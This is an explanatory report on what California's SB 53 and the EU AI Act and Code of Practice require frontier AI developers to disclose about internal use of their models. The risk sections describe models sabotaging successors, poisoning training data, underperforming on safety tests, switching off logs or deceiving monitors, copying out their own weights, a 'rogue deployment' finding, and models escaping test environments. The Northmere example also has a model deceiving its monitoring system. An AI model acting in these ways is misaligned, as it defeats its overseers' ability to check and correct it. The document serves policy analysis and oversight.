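# What frontier AI developers disclose about internal use of their models under California and EU rules

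## What is internal use of a frontier model, and why do regulators ask about it?

Internal use is a company's use of its own artificial intelligence (AI) models. Staff at companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use these models to write code, run experiments, test other models and produce training data, often with models that nobody outside the company can access yet. Some of those models go on sale weeks or months later, and others are never sold.

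California and the European Union now ask developers to document this use and its risks. California does so through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026. The EU does so through the AI Act and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Under both sets of rules, some documents are public and others go only to a government office.

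### From training to release

The term "frontier model" usually means one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. *California SB 53* (2025) defines it more precisely. The statute covers models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, if the developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train them, including later rounds of training. Computing power is only a rough measure of capability, and the most capable models change over time, so the statute also provides for updates. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definition.

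The first stage of training a model produces a very large set of numbers called weights. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The company saves snapshots of the model along the way, and internal use often starts with these, before training has finished. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary, cites Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the company gave staff several snapshots late in training and a growing number of staff adopted the model over time.

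OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's development and release into three stages. During research, the company contains the model in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. In the second stage, which OpenAI calls "internal deployment", it monitors the model closely and tests its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The third stage is release to outsiders, when misuse and misbehaviour at scale become the main worry. Staff keep using the model after its release, so internal use continues during the third stage.

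The period of internal use before release varies considerably. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, think that this period has since become shorter. They cite GPT-5, which outside testers had for three weeks before release, but this is thin evidence because OpenAI's own staff may have had the model for longer. Their other example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had access to an early version from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. Anthropic then gave the model only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. It said that it did not plan a general release, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

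*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios in November, reported that employees at the two companies feared some models might be too dangerous ever to release. A model that is never released can fall outside rules written for products. SB 53, for instance, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Under that definition, a company has not deployed a model that only its own staff use.

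### Competing definitions

The literature mostly calls internal use "internal deployment", but researchers disagree about what the term covers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer that much later work starts from, defines it as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization" and considers only highly advanced systems with broad capabilities. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same wording but adds that the system must already be doing work, which separates internal use from development. Pistillo notes that Meta's safety framework also refers to models available only to Meta personnel.

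This definition covers the models that outsiders know least about. Its weakness is that it stops applying to a model once the model is released, even if internal use hasn't changed. For example, engineers might spend two months using a model to edit the code that trains its successor, then continue with the same permissions and the same amount of human review after the company puts the model on sale.

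For this reason, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) classifies models by the work they do rather than by whether only the developer can use them. A model counts if the developer uses it for "privileged tasks", which materially shape the company's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. The paper lists AI research itself, machine learning engineering, generating training data, model evaluations, alignment and safety research, and maintaining core infrastructure. Most of the paper's questions, such as how much autonomy the model has and who checks its output, apply whether or not the public can also buy the model. The paper uses a separate term, "unreleased models", for those that only the developer can use.

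A test based on tasks also has gaps. Pistillo counts use in a company's legal or human resources department as internal, but neither is on the list of privileged tasks. Kwon and Casper describe a more troubling case, in which a company runs a highly capable system over detailed records of its users' behaviour to make its service more engaging. That could affect a great many people without involving AI research. Charnock and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that developers are very likely to use an unreleased model for privileged tasks anyway. They are probably right about the most capable models, but outsiders have little means of checking.

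Delaney and colleagues offer a compromise that includes every unreleased model, and also released models when the version that staff use has enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. The test is therefore how much the models available to staff differ from those available to customers. This excludes an employee who summarises a contract with the ordinary public product, which seems sensible.

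The disagreement matters because SB 53 doesn't define "internal use." A developer that took the phrase to mean exclusively internal use could limit its assessments to unreleased models. The broader reading, which also covers internal use of released models, fits the text better because the statute defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not it has been released.

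### The risks that motivate reporting

The same model can be more dangerous inside a company than outside it because it is set up differently. Customers reach a model through a controlled interface, with filters and logging. Staff may be able to rewrite its standing instructions, connect it to other AI systems, or let it change experimental code and start training runs. Researchers also work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Kwon and Casper explain that companies accept this because the users are employees, not anonymous strangers, and the company controls the environment. These are fair reasons to worry less about casual misuse, but they are much less reassuring if the problem is the model's own behaviour.

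Much of the concern is about how internal use affects later models. When a model writes training data, grades another model's answers or edits training code, its mistakes can pass into the next model, which staff may then use to build the one after. Charnock and colleagues include both ordinary undetected errors and sabotage in this concern. Delaney and colleagues set errors aside and focus on deliberate harm by a person or a model, such as poisoning training data or corrupting the automated graders used in training. They warn that such changes could compound over time and be hard to detect. A model might also deliberately underperform in a safety test, so that its developer underrates it and relaxes the controls.

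When the primer appeared in 2025, how seriously to take deliberate sabotage by a model was largely conjecture. Stix and colleagues could cite only clumsy attempts at covert misbehaviour in controlled experiments, and they said that part of their account was speculative because companies published so little. Better evidence came a year later, after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, obtained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about their use. The main finding of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge. The finding is qualified, but it rests on direct study of the models, which nobody outside the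 companies could offer in 2025.

Access to sensitive systems makes any such failure worse. An internal model may be able to read or alter training infrastructure, safety tests, security controls and the company's private code. Developers grant this access because it makes the model more useful, so they cannot remove the risk without losing some of the benefit. Human review is the usual check on AI-written code, but Stix and colleagues expect there to be more code than people can review.

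The risk of theft is harder to use as an argument for rules aimed specifically at internal use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an early statement of the case from January 2025, points out that a company exposes the public to some danger just by storing a powerful model's weights. A thief can take the weights even if the company stops staff from using the model, but this is also true of a model on sale. Delaney and colleagues judge that an outside hacker would find an unreleased model no easier to steal than a released one, and possibly harder. They therefore concentrate on theft from inside, either by an employee with access or by a model that copies its own weights out. Release does matter for judging the damage, because outsiders can hardly estimate what a stolen model could do if they have never tested it.

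Insiders can also do harm without stealing anything. An employee with access to a helpful-only model can get help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon that the public version would refuse to give. METR adds a political objection, that society probably does not want a few individuals deciding in secret how to use extremely powerful systems. Stix and colleagues describe a company, or a small group within one, gaining enough power to disrupt democratic institutions. This scenario depends more than any other in the primer on capabilities that did not yet exist when the primer was written.

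The last concern is speed. If models do a growing share of AI research, each generation can help to build the next one sooner, and governments may have less time to prepare than the public record suggests. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview, a model that most of the public could not use, made them about four times as productive on average, according to Charnock and colleagues. Higher productivity does not translate directly into faster progress, since experiments also need computing power and time. Commercial incentives could widen the gap between internal and public models, because a company may hesitate to sell competitors a tool that speeds up their research too. Kwon and Casper put internal use "upstream" of the products that regulators examine, since choices that no outsider can scrutinise determine which products are released and when.

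Testing a model before release does little about the risks of internal use. METR compares such tests with crash tests for cars, which make sense because a car mainly endangers the people who buy and use it. If staff have already worked with a model for weeks, a test just before release comes too late to prevent harm from that work. METR would rather see developers treated like laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which must take strong security measures long before anything leaves the building.

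Regulators also cannot learn about an internal model from customer complaints, outside research or press coverage, as they can with a product on the market, so they have to ask the developer.

### Which documents exist, and who reads them

How much the public should learn about internal use is a separate question from whether regulators should ask about it. A detailed account of how a company monitors its staff and models could help someone evade that monitoring. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend that companies give regulators information on insider threats in a confidential annex, but consider reporting on model misbehaviour more suitable for a public summary. The California and EU rules also separate what goes to the public from what goes to regulators, based on the type of document.

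| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework: how the developer assesses and manages severe risks | Large frontier developers in California; signatories of the Code's Safety and Security chapter in the EU | Anyone, for the California version; the AI Office, for the full EU version | Yes in California, with redactions allowed; the AI Office receives an unredacted copy |
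| Transparency report, often part of a system card: a released model's uses, limits and, for large developers, risk assessments | Frontier developers in California | Anyone | Yes, at or before release |
| Internal-use summary: assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers in California | Office of Emergency Services (OES), limited to staff who need to know | No |
| Model Report: a model's systemic risks and safeguards | Signatories of the Code's Safety and Security chapter | AI Office | Not in full |
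| Incident report: a serious failure or harm involving a model | Frontier developers in California, where members of the public may also report; signatories in the EU | OES; AI Office | No; from 2027 OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information |

California counts a developer as "large" if its annual revenue is above $500 million. OES is the state's emergency agency, and the AI Office is the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI. A developer can write one document for both jurisdictions. For example, OpenAI (2026) wrote its Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May, with both SB 53 and the Code in mind.

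California and EU law both protect the confidential entries. California exempts internal-use summaries and incident reports from its public records law, so a journalist cannot obtain them by request. The AI Act's confidentiality article covers information that developers send to the AI Office under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

Some disclosures are due only when a developer releases a model, so they can miss a model that stays inside the company. The transparency report is due at release, and Kwon and Casper read the Code as tying the detailed Model Report to a model's arrival on the market. On their reading, the more general framework is the main EU document on purely internal systems. The internal-use summary is due every three months regardless of release, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates to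 OES.

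## What does California's law require developers to report about internal use?

A single sentence of SB 53 creates the requirement for an internal-use summary. Other clauses determine what the public learns about internal use, which accidents developers must report, and the penalties for lying. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the text Governor Gavin Newsom signed, puts most of these duties in two sections of the state's Business and Professions Code. Section 22757.12 covers the documents developers prepare routinely, and Section 22757.13 covers incidents and the work of the Office of Emergency Services (OES).

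These duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines narrowly. It covers foreseeable and material risks from developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, if these activities could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

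- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This leaves out some reasons to worry about internal use. A model that escapes its developer's control or an employee who uses a helpful-only model to plan a biological attack could qualify. Faster AI research does not qualify by itself. Sabotage that passes from one model to the next is hard to fit in, because its effects could build up over several generations without any single incident.

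### The public framework

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework that covers ten topics, the last of which is internal use. The developer must describe its approach to assessing and managing catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. This includes the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms, for example by switching off its activity logs or hiding its actions from a monitoring system.

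The developer must also describe how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering, by insiders as well as outsiders, and how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The statute doesn't define "extensively". The term probably covers adoption by the whole engineering department but not a trial by ten researchers. A company that expands access gradually could conduct its review at almost any point between the two.

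Read literally, the review clause requires developers only to describe how they approach reviewing their assessments as part of such a decision. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), a law firm's summary, goes further and states that developers must carry out the review. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis from September, supports the literal reading. It says the bill sets no particular standards and has developers explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

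Once a developer has a framework, it must implement and comply with it. A company that promises a review before every internal launch therefore breaks the law if it skips one. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague, because a company that promises little has less to comply with.

The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change, so the public can see when a company loosens its rules on internal use. The developer may redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If it does, it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

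### The confidential summary

A framework can describe how a company assesses internal use without giving the results. The results go in the internal-use summary, which section 22757.12(d) requires large frontier developers to send to OES, by default every three months. The summary must cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. A company with revenue of $500 million or less has no such duty, however powerful its model is or how heavily its staff rely on it.

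Section 22757.13(b) requires OES to set up a confidential channel for internal-use summaries and to protect them from unauthorised access. The statute also requires OES to review every incident report that a developer submits. OES staff can read the internal-use summaries too, but the statute does not explicitly require them to.

A developer would still have to send the summaries even if it could follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's. OES may designate a federal rule as equivalent, but a developer can then substitute it only for the requirements in section 22757.13. The duty to send summaries is in section 22757.12.

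### Incidents, false statements and penalties

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Of the listed incidents, this is the closest to the concerns about internal use.

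The incident report has four required fields: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident "was associated with internal use of a frontier model". The phrase "associated with" is broader than "caused by" and would plausibly cover both an employee's attack using an internal model and misbehaviour by the model itself.

Section 22757.12(e) bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. It also bans large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The clause isn't limited to public statements, so it should apply to a summary that only OES reads. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If a manager sincerely tells OES that monitoring covers all internal use, but never checked, the statement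 may not count as reasonable.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. It applies when a large frontier developer:

- fails to publish or transmit a compliant document;
- makes a prohibited statement;
- fails to report an incident;
- fails to follow its own framework.

A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this category. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations, so failing to submit a summary covering three models could count as one violation or three. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't apply to them.

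Enforcement also requires someone to notice a violation. Developers send the summaries to OES, not to the Attorney General, and outsiders cannot compare a summary with what happened inside the company. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argued that catching violations would depend almost entirely on insiders speaking up. SB 53 protects employees who report violations to the Attorney General, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works with an internal model but has no such responsibility must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

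### How the assessments became confidential

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then convened a group of experts on frontier models. The group warned in its June 2025 report that capable systems might learn to deceive people and get around oversight, and added that policies on "internal deployment" were common for other high-risk technologies. In a letter reprinted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), supporters told legislators that the bill's requirement to manage internal-use risks directly mirrored the report.

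The Assembly committee's July 2025 analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), describes a version of the bill that would have required developers to publish on their websites any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers would also have had to announce their reporting schedule, "specified in days", in a public safety protocol, the forerunner of the framework. They could have redacted sensitive material. The committee also wanted the bill to require assessments of dangerous capabilities and, from 2030, yearly independent audits of whether developers followed their protocols.

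By the committee's next hearing, on 11 September, Wiener had accepted amendments that changed nearly all of this. The September analysis lists the removal of internal-use assessments from public disclosure among the concessions to opponents. Instead of publishing the assessments, a developer would send summaries to OES, and it could tell OES its schedule privately. The amendments also removed the separate category of dangerous capabilities and the audits, but they added the incident report's question about internal use, which was not in the July text.

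The switch almost certainly happened on 5 September. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an Assembly floor analysis of the 2 September version, describes developers reporting incidents to the Attorney General and doesn't mention OES. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a log of the bill's progress, records amendments on the Assembly floor on 5 September. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September, the Senate agreed the next day, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. Legislators and campaigners therefore had a week to consider the confidential version before the Assembly voted. The committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

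In September, staff kept much of their original case for the provision but dropped their reason for publishing the information. Both their July and September analyses called the provision particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment. The July analysis added that publication would help "decisionmakers, experts, and the public" prepare for those risks, but staff removed that sentence in September. They also replaced the promise of a "holistic transparency framework" giving insight into development with a promise of "some insight".

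Nobody in these records says who asked for confidentiality. In CalMatters' transcript of the September hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener said he had worked with "stakeholders including the administration" before making the amendments. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, also said the final changes came from negotiations with the Governor's administration and stakeholders. Both were describing the amendments as a whole, not the confidentiality change in particular.

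In July an industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to public disclosure, comparing publishing a developer's cybersecurity practices to a bank putting the location of its security cameras online. That complaint was about the safety protocol, and internal-use assessments are not singled out in the excerpt of its letter in the July analysis. In September the coalition objected to confidential reporting too, calling reports every three months unnecessary and warning that OES would need "ironclad safeguards" against criminals and foreign adversaries. Anthropic, which supported the bill, mentioned the confidential summaries approvingly in its letter but did not say it had asked for them.

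Other amendments are easier to trace to these letters. The July definition of catastrophic risk covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The coalition called this contradictory and too broad, and the enacted law mentions only a single incident. The coalition also wanted the ban on false statements to require intent, or at least recklessness. The law instead includes the good-faith exception, which protects developers less because an honest statement must also be reasonable. The confidentiality change could plausibly have come from a request by industry or by the Governor's office, but the evidence doesn't establish either.

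The Legislature justified withholding internal-use assessments by finding, in the enacted bill, that publishing information from them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a reasonable argument for withholding details of a weakness that a developer hasn't fixed, but a weaker one for withholding everything, since the July version of the bill already allowed redactions for public safety and cybersecurity.

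### What the text leaves open

#### Which activities count as internal use

The statute's wording favours including internal use of released models, but developers could cite the legislative history to argue for leaving it out. At the September hearing, Wiener, the bill's author, described the confidential reports as covering models that companies use internally and have not deployed. Staff also justified the summary by noting that transparency reports cover only released models. But the Legislature instructed that the Act "shall be liberally construed", and the broader reading still seems better.

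The line between using a model and developing it is also uncertain. The definition of catastrophic risk lists development, storage, use and deployment separately, while the summary covers only risk from "internal use". A developer might argue that safety testing is development, or that the theft of stored weights is a risk of storage, and leave both out of the summary. The argument is much less convincing when a model writes code or training data for its successor, because the developer is plainly using the old model to develop the new one.

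The statute's definition of a frontier model covers a model that "was trained" beyond the computing threshold, so an early snapshot that staff try out before training passes that threshold may not yet qualify. A developer could leave its use out of the summary even if everyone expects the finished model to be a frontier model.

#### Whether a developer must make an assessment

Section 22757.12(d) can be read as requiring a developer to summarise "any assessment" of the risk from internal use only if it has made one. On this reading, the section does not itself require developers to assess that risk.

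The framework requirement makes it harder for developers to treat assessments as optional. They must describe how they assess risk from internal use and then follow that description, so a company that never made an assessment would struggle to comply. The three-month default for reporting would also be odd if the Legislature expected assessments to be optional. Another law firm's account, Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, describes the duty as submitting "rolling summaries", which suggests a continuing series.

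Together, the clauses probably require developers to make assessments, but at the times and in the circumstances that their own frameworks set out. Section 22757.12(d) sets a timetable only for sending summaries of those assessments. If a framework calls for a new assessment only when a model becomes markedly more capable, OES might receive nothing new for several quarters.

The word "any" may also broaden the duty. The transparency report only has to summarise assessments made under the developer's framework, but the clause on internal use has no such limit. An urgent memo by the security team or a study by an outside evaluator could therefore count even if the framework never mentioned it. Developers might reply that "assessment" means a formal exercise, not every document that discusses a danger.

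Developers seem to have to send OES summaries even of assessments that find no catastrophic risk. Section 22757.13(b) describes the summaries as covering assessments of "the potential for" catastrophic risk, which would include those that found little or none. A developer could argue otherwise, because the law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk. On that reading, an assessment that finds no such risk isn't an assessment *of catastrophic risk* and need not be reported to OES.

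#### What a summary must contain

The statute specifies the contents of a transparency report and an incident report, but not of an internal-use summary. It doesn't require the developer to name the model, state how many employees use it, describe its permissions or explain how the company tested it. A developer might be able to comply with a single paragraph concluding that the risk is low.

A developer's summary must describe an assessment fairly enough to count as a summary, since the penalty applies to failing to transmit a "compliant document". It also must not mislead, which should rule out reporting a reassuring conclusion while omitting a test that contradicted it. A developer could meet both requirements without giving much detail. OES could design a form with more specific questions, but it is unclear whether developers would have to answer them, because OES's express power to make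 regulations under these sections concerns only equivalent federal incident rules.

#### When the summary is due

A developer may replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule" by telling OES in writing, without needing approval. On one reading, the developer has wide discretion and could submit a summary once a year or after each major assessment. On another, three months is the standard for judging what is reasonable, so a developer that wants to report less often needs a good reason, such as a slower cycle of new models. The Attorney General could test which reading is correct by suing over a late summary, but would first have to learn what schedule the developer had chosen.

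The phrase "written updates, as appropriate" at the end of the sentence could grammatically refer to either the schedule or the summaries. If it refers to the schedule, the developer only has to tell OES about a new timetable. If it refers to the summaries, the developer should also write to OES when something important changes between regular submissions. The second reading would make the duty considerably more useful, particularly for a developer that reports once a year.

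#### Whether release makes the assessment public

When it releases a model, a large frontier developer must publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it made of the model under its framework. Read literally, this includes assessments of the model's internal use before release, since the framework has to cover internal use. The July and September analyses support leaving those assessments out of the summaries, because the Legislature deliberately moved them out of public view and created a separate channel for them. Developers will probably prefer that reading, and a court might well agree. Still, the clause on transparency reports contains no exception for internal use.

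### A worked timeline

Northmere, an invented example, is a large frontier developer whose new model has passed the computing threshold. Its staff start using the model on 10 January 2026, and the company releases it on 20 June. Northmere keeps the three-month interval and counts from 1 January, when the law took effect. On 5 May, it discovers that the model has deceived the company's monitoring system. The deception qualifies as a critical safety incident but poses no imminent risk to anyone's life.

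| Date | What Northmere must do | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 10 January | Publish its framework | Everyone | The framework, possibly with redactions |
| 10 January: staff use begins | Carry out any review that its framework promises | Nobody outside the company | Nothing new |
| 1 April | Send a summary of any internal-use assessment | OES | Nothing |
| 20 May: 15 days after the discovery | Report the incident and mark it as associated with internal use | OES | Nothing |
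| 20 June: release | Publish a transparency report | Everyone | The model's release date, intended uses and restrictions, summaries of risk assessments and their results, and the extent of outside evaluation |
| 1 July | Send the next summary, which on the broader reading also covers internal use since the release | OES | Nothing |
| From 1 January 2027 | Nothing further for this incident | The Legislature and the Governor receive a yearly report from OES | Anonymised, combined information on incidents, if that report is public |

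Staff use the model for 161 days before the public receives any document about it. The transparency report must give the release date but doesn't have to say when internal use began, so a reader could not work out how long that period was. OES receives the first summary after 81 days. Northmere doesn't have to notify OES on 10 January, however capable the model is.

When OES receives a summary depends on the date of the assessment as well as the reporting schedule. If Northmere finishes its first assessment on 5 April, just too late for one submission, it can include the result in the next. OES would then receive its first summary about the model on 1 July, 11 days after customers gained access. If Northmere followed an annual schedule that OES had no reason to challenge, the summary might not arrive until January 2027.

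If Northmere decides in June not to release the model, it does not have to publish a transparency report. It must keep sending summaries of any assessments to OES for as long as staff use the model, but the framework is the only document the public is sure to have, and it does not have to mention the model.

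## What do the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice require about internal use?

The EU AI Act has no clause like California's that names internal use. Whether it covers a model that only the developer's staff use depends on how one reads several definitions. If the Act does cover such a model, the developer may have to send the AI Office a detailed report before staff start using it. If not, the report is due only when the developer releases the model in the EU.

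The relevant duties come from Article 55, which applies to developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties: test the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models and their infrastructure secure. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

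### Does the Act cover a model that stays inside the company?

Article 2 treats AI models and AI systems differently. A system, such as a coding assistant, is a model together with the interface, tools and permissions that make it usable. The Act covers companies that place a system on the EU market or put it into service, which under Article 3(11) includes supplying it for their own use in the Union. For general-purpose models, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing on the market.

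A developer can use that difference to argue that an unreleased model falls outside the Act. It can also cite Article 3(63), which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market from its definition of a general-purpose model.

Pistillo gives two arguments for applying the Act to unreleased models, in an analysis that began as *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a memo from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The first relies on a broad definition of the market. Under Article 3(10), a company makes a model available if it supplies it for use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", even if nobody pays. The Act doesn't define that phrase, so Pistillo borrows from other EU law. The Commission's guide to product rules refers to a business-related context, and a 2023 regulation on deforestation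 includes goods that a trader uses in its own business. On this definition, a developer that gave a model to its engineers in Paris would have placed it on the market. Pistillo has doubts about this argument because it leaves almost no difference between placing a model on the market and putting it into service.

The second argument, which Pistillo finds more persuasive, uses Recital 97, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act. Under this recital, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into the developer's own AI system and puts that system into service. Frontier models nearly always need such a system to do useful work inside a company. A model that edits code, for example, needs access to the code and somewhere to run it. Pistillo adds that otherwise the Act would, oddly, cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those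 built on the most capable ones.

Under Recital 97, however, the obligations for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes", provided these are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this exception in a footnote but leaves it out of the conclusion, though it could determine whether the obligations apply in many cases. A company that screens job applicants with an unreleased model affects people's rights. If it uses the model to filter requests to a public chatbot, it could hardly call that work inessential to the service. AI research is harder to classify. A model that generates most of the training data for the next product looks essential to that product, but one that helps engineers finish the same code sooner may be useful without being essential.

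A developer could also object to relying on a recital. EU courts use recitals to interpret the articles of a law, not to override them, as Pistillo points out about a different recital. Article 2(1)(a) covers models only when a company places them on the market, so the developer could argue that a recital cannot add another way for a model to be covered. But Recital 97 seems only to explain what "placed on the market" means. In the cases Pistillo cites, no court has had to decide between these two arguments.

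Location is another difficulty, because the definitions refer to use in the Union or on the Union market. Pistillo thinks an American developer could come within the Act by letting staff in a European office use an internal coding agent. Article 2(1)(c) goes further and could apply when European staff use research results that an AI system produced abroad. But the systemic-risk duties in Article 55 apply to models, which Article 2(1)(c) does not cover. A developer that restricts an unreleased model to staff in the United States therefore has a good argument that those duties do not apply.

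#### Exceptions for research and testing

Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A developer might claim this exemption for a model that is used only to help build other models. Pistillo considers the exemption narrow, because Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research.

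The Act doesn't define scientific or product-oriented research, so Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which separates them by scale and purpose. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, training a model with a deliberate flaw to study deception would be scientific, while using a model to improve the company's training methods would be product-oriented. The analogy is limited because scientific research can be very large, as Pistillo acknowledges with the example of the Large Hadron Collider, and because EU data protection law describes it broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. Even so, the words "sole purpose" should exclude a general-purpose model that staff also use for everyday coding.

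Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model or system into service or places it on the market. Pistillo reads this exemption as ending when internal use begins. It is unclear exactly which earlier activities it covers, but a developer could plausibly say that a cybersecurity test of an unfinished model is "testing".

This became a practical question in the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reported that legal experts questioned how far the EU's powers extend to such cases. OpenAI found that a research model available only internally had the broadest confirmed role in one of the break-ins, at the AI platform Hugging Face. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, uses that finding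 to warn companies against assuming that the Act doesn't cover models kept in-house.

#### The Commission's position

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, a developer can place a model on the market without releasing it. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market include offering it through an interface for software developers, copying it onto a customer's infrastructure, and using it for internal processes.

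For the last example, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the duties extend to internal processes only if they are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or if they affect people's rights in the Union. This condition closely follows Recital 97. It supports Pistillo's general conclusion, but for fewer models than the argument about system integration would cover.

The guidelines leave it unclear how the Act applies to models used for AI research. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), another law firm's commentary, notes that the Commission had promised to clarify how the duties apply during development, but that the guidelines explain little about this. The Act probably covers an unreleased model if staff in the EU use it for work that an existing product depends on. Whether it covers a model used only for research is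 much less certain, especially if all the researchers are outside the EU.

### What signatories of the Code must do before release

The Code's Safety and Security chapter defines "use" of a model as use "by the Signatory or other actors" (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*), so commitments about use cover the developer's own staff. Signatories also recognise that they should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release.

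The European Commission's official signatory page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter probably doesn't apply to most signatories, since the experts who led its drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have models with systemic risk. Meta has not signed the Code. It must still comply with the Act, but it can choose other methods and has not committed to answering the chapter's specific questions about internal use.

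| Part of the chapter | What signatories must do about internal use | When |
|---|---|---|
| Measures 1.1 and 1.4: framework | Describe how they manage systemic risk, taking into account models they are developing or using | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before release; the AI Office gets access within five business days of approval |
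| Measure 1.2: assessment | Run lighter tests at trigger points they choose | Throughout the model's life, with a full assessment at least before release |
| Measure 4.2: decision to proceed | Develop or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable | Throughout the model's life |
| Commitment 6 and Appendix 4: security | Protect unreleased weights from outsiders, staff and AI models | Until they publish or securely delete the weights |
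| Commitment 7: Model Report | Describe the model, its use, its risks and the safeguards | By release in the EU, with later updates |
| Commitment 9: serious incidents | Report the incident and the model's part in it | Within 2 to 15 days of learning that the model was involved, depending on the harm |

#### Assessment during development

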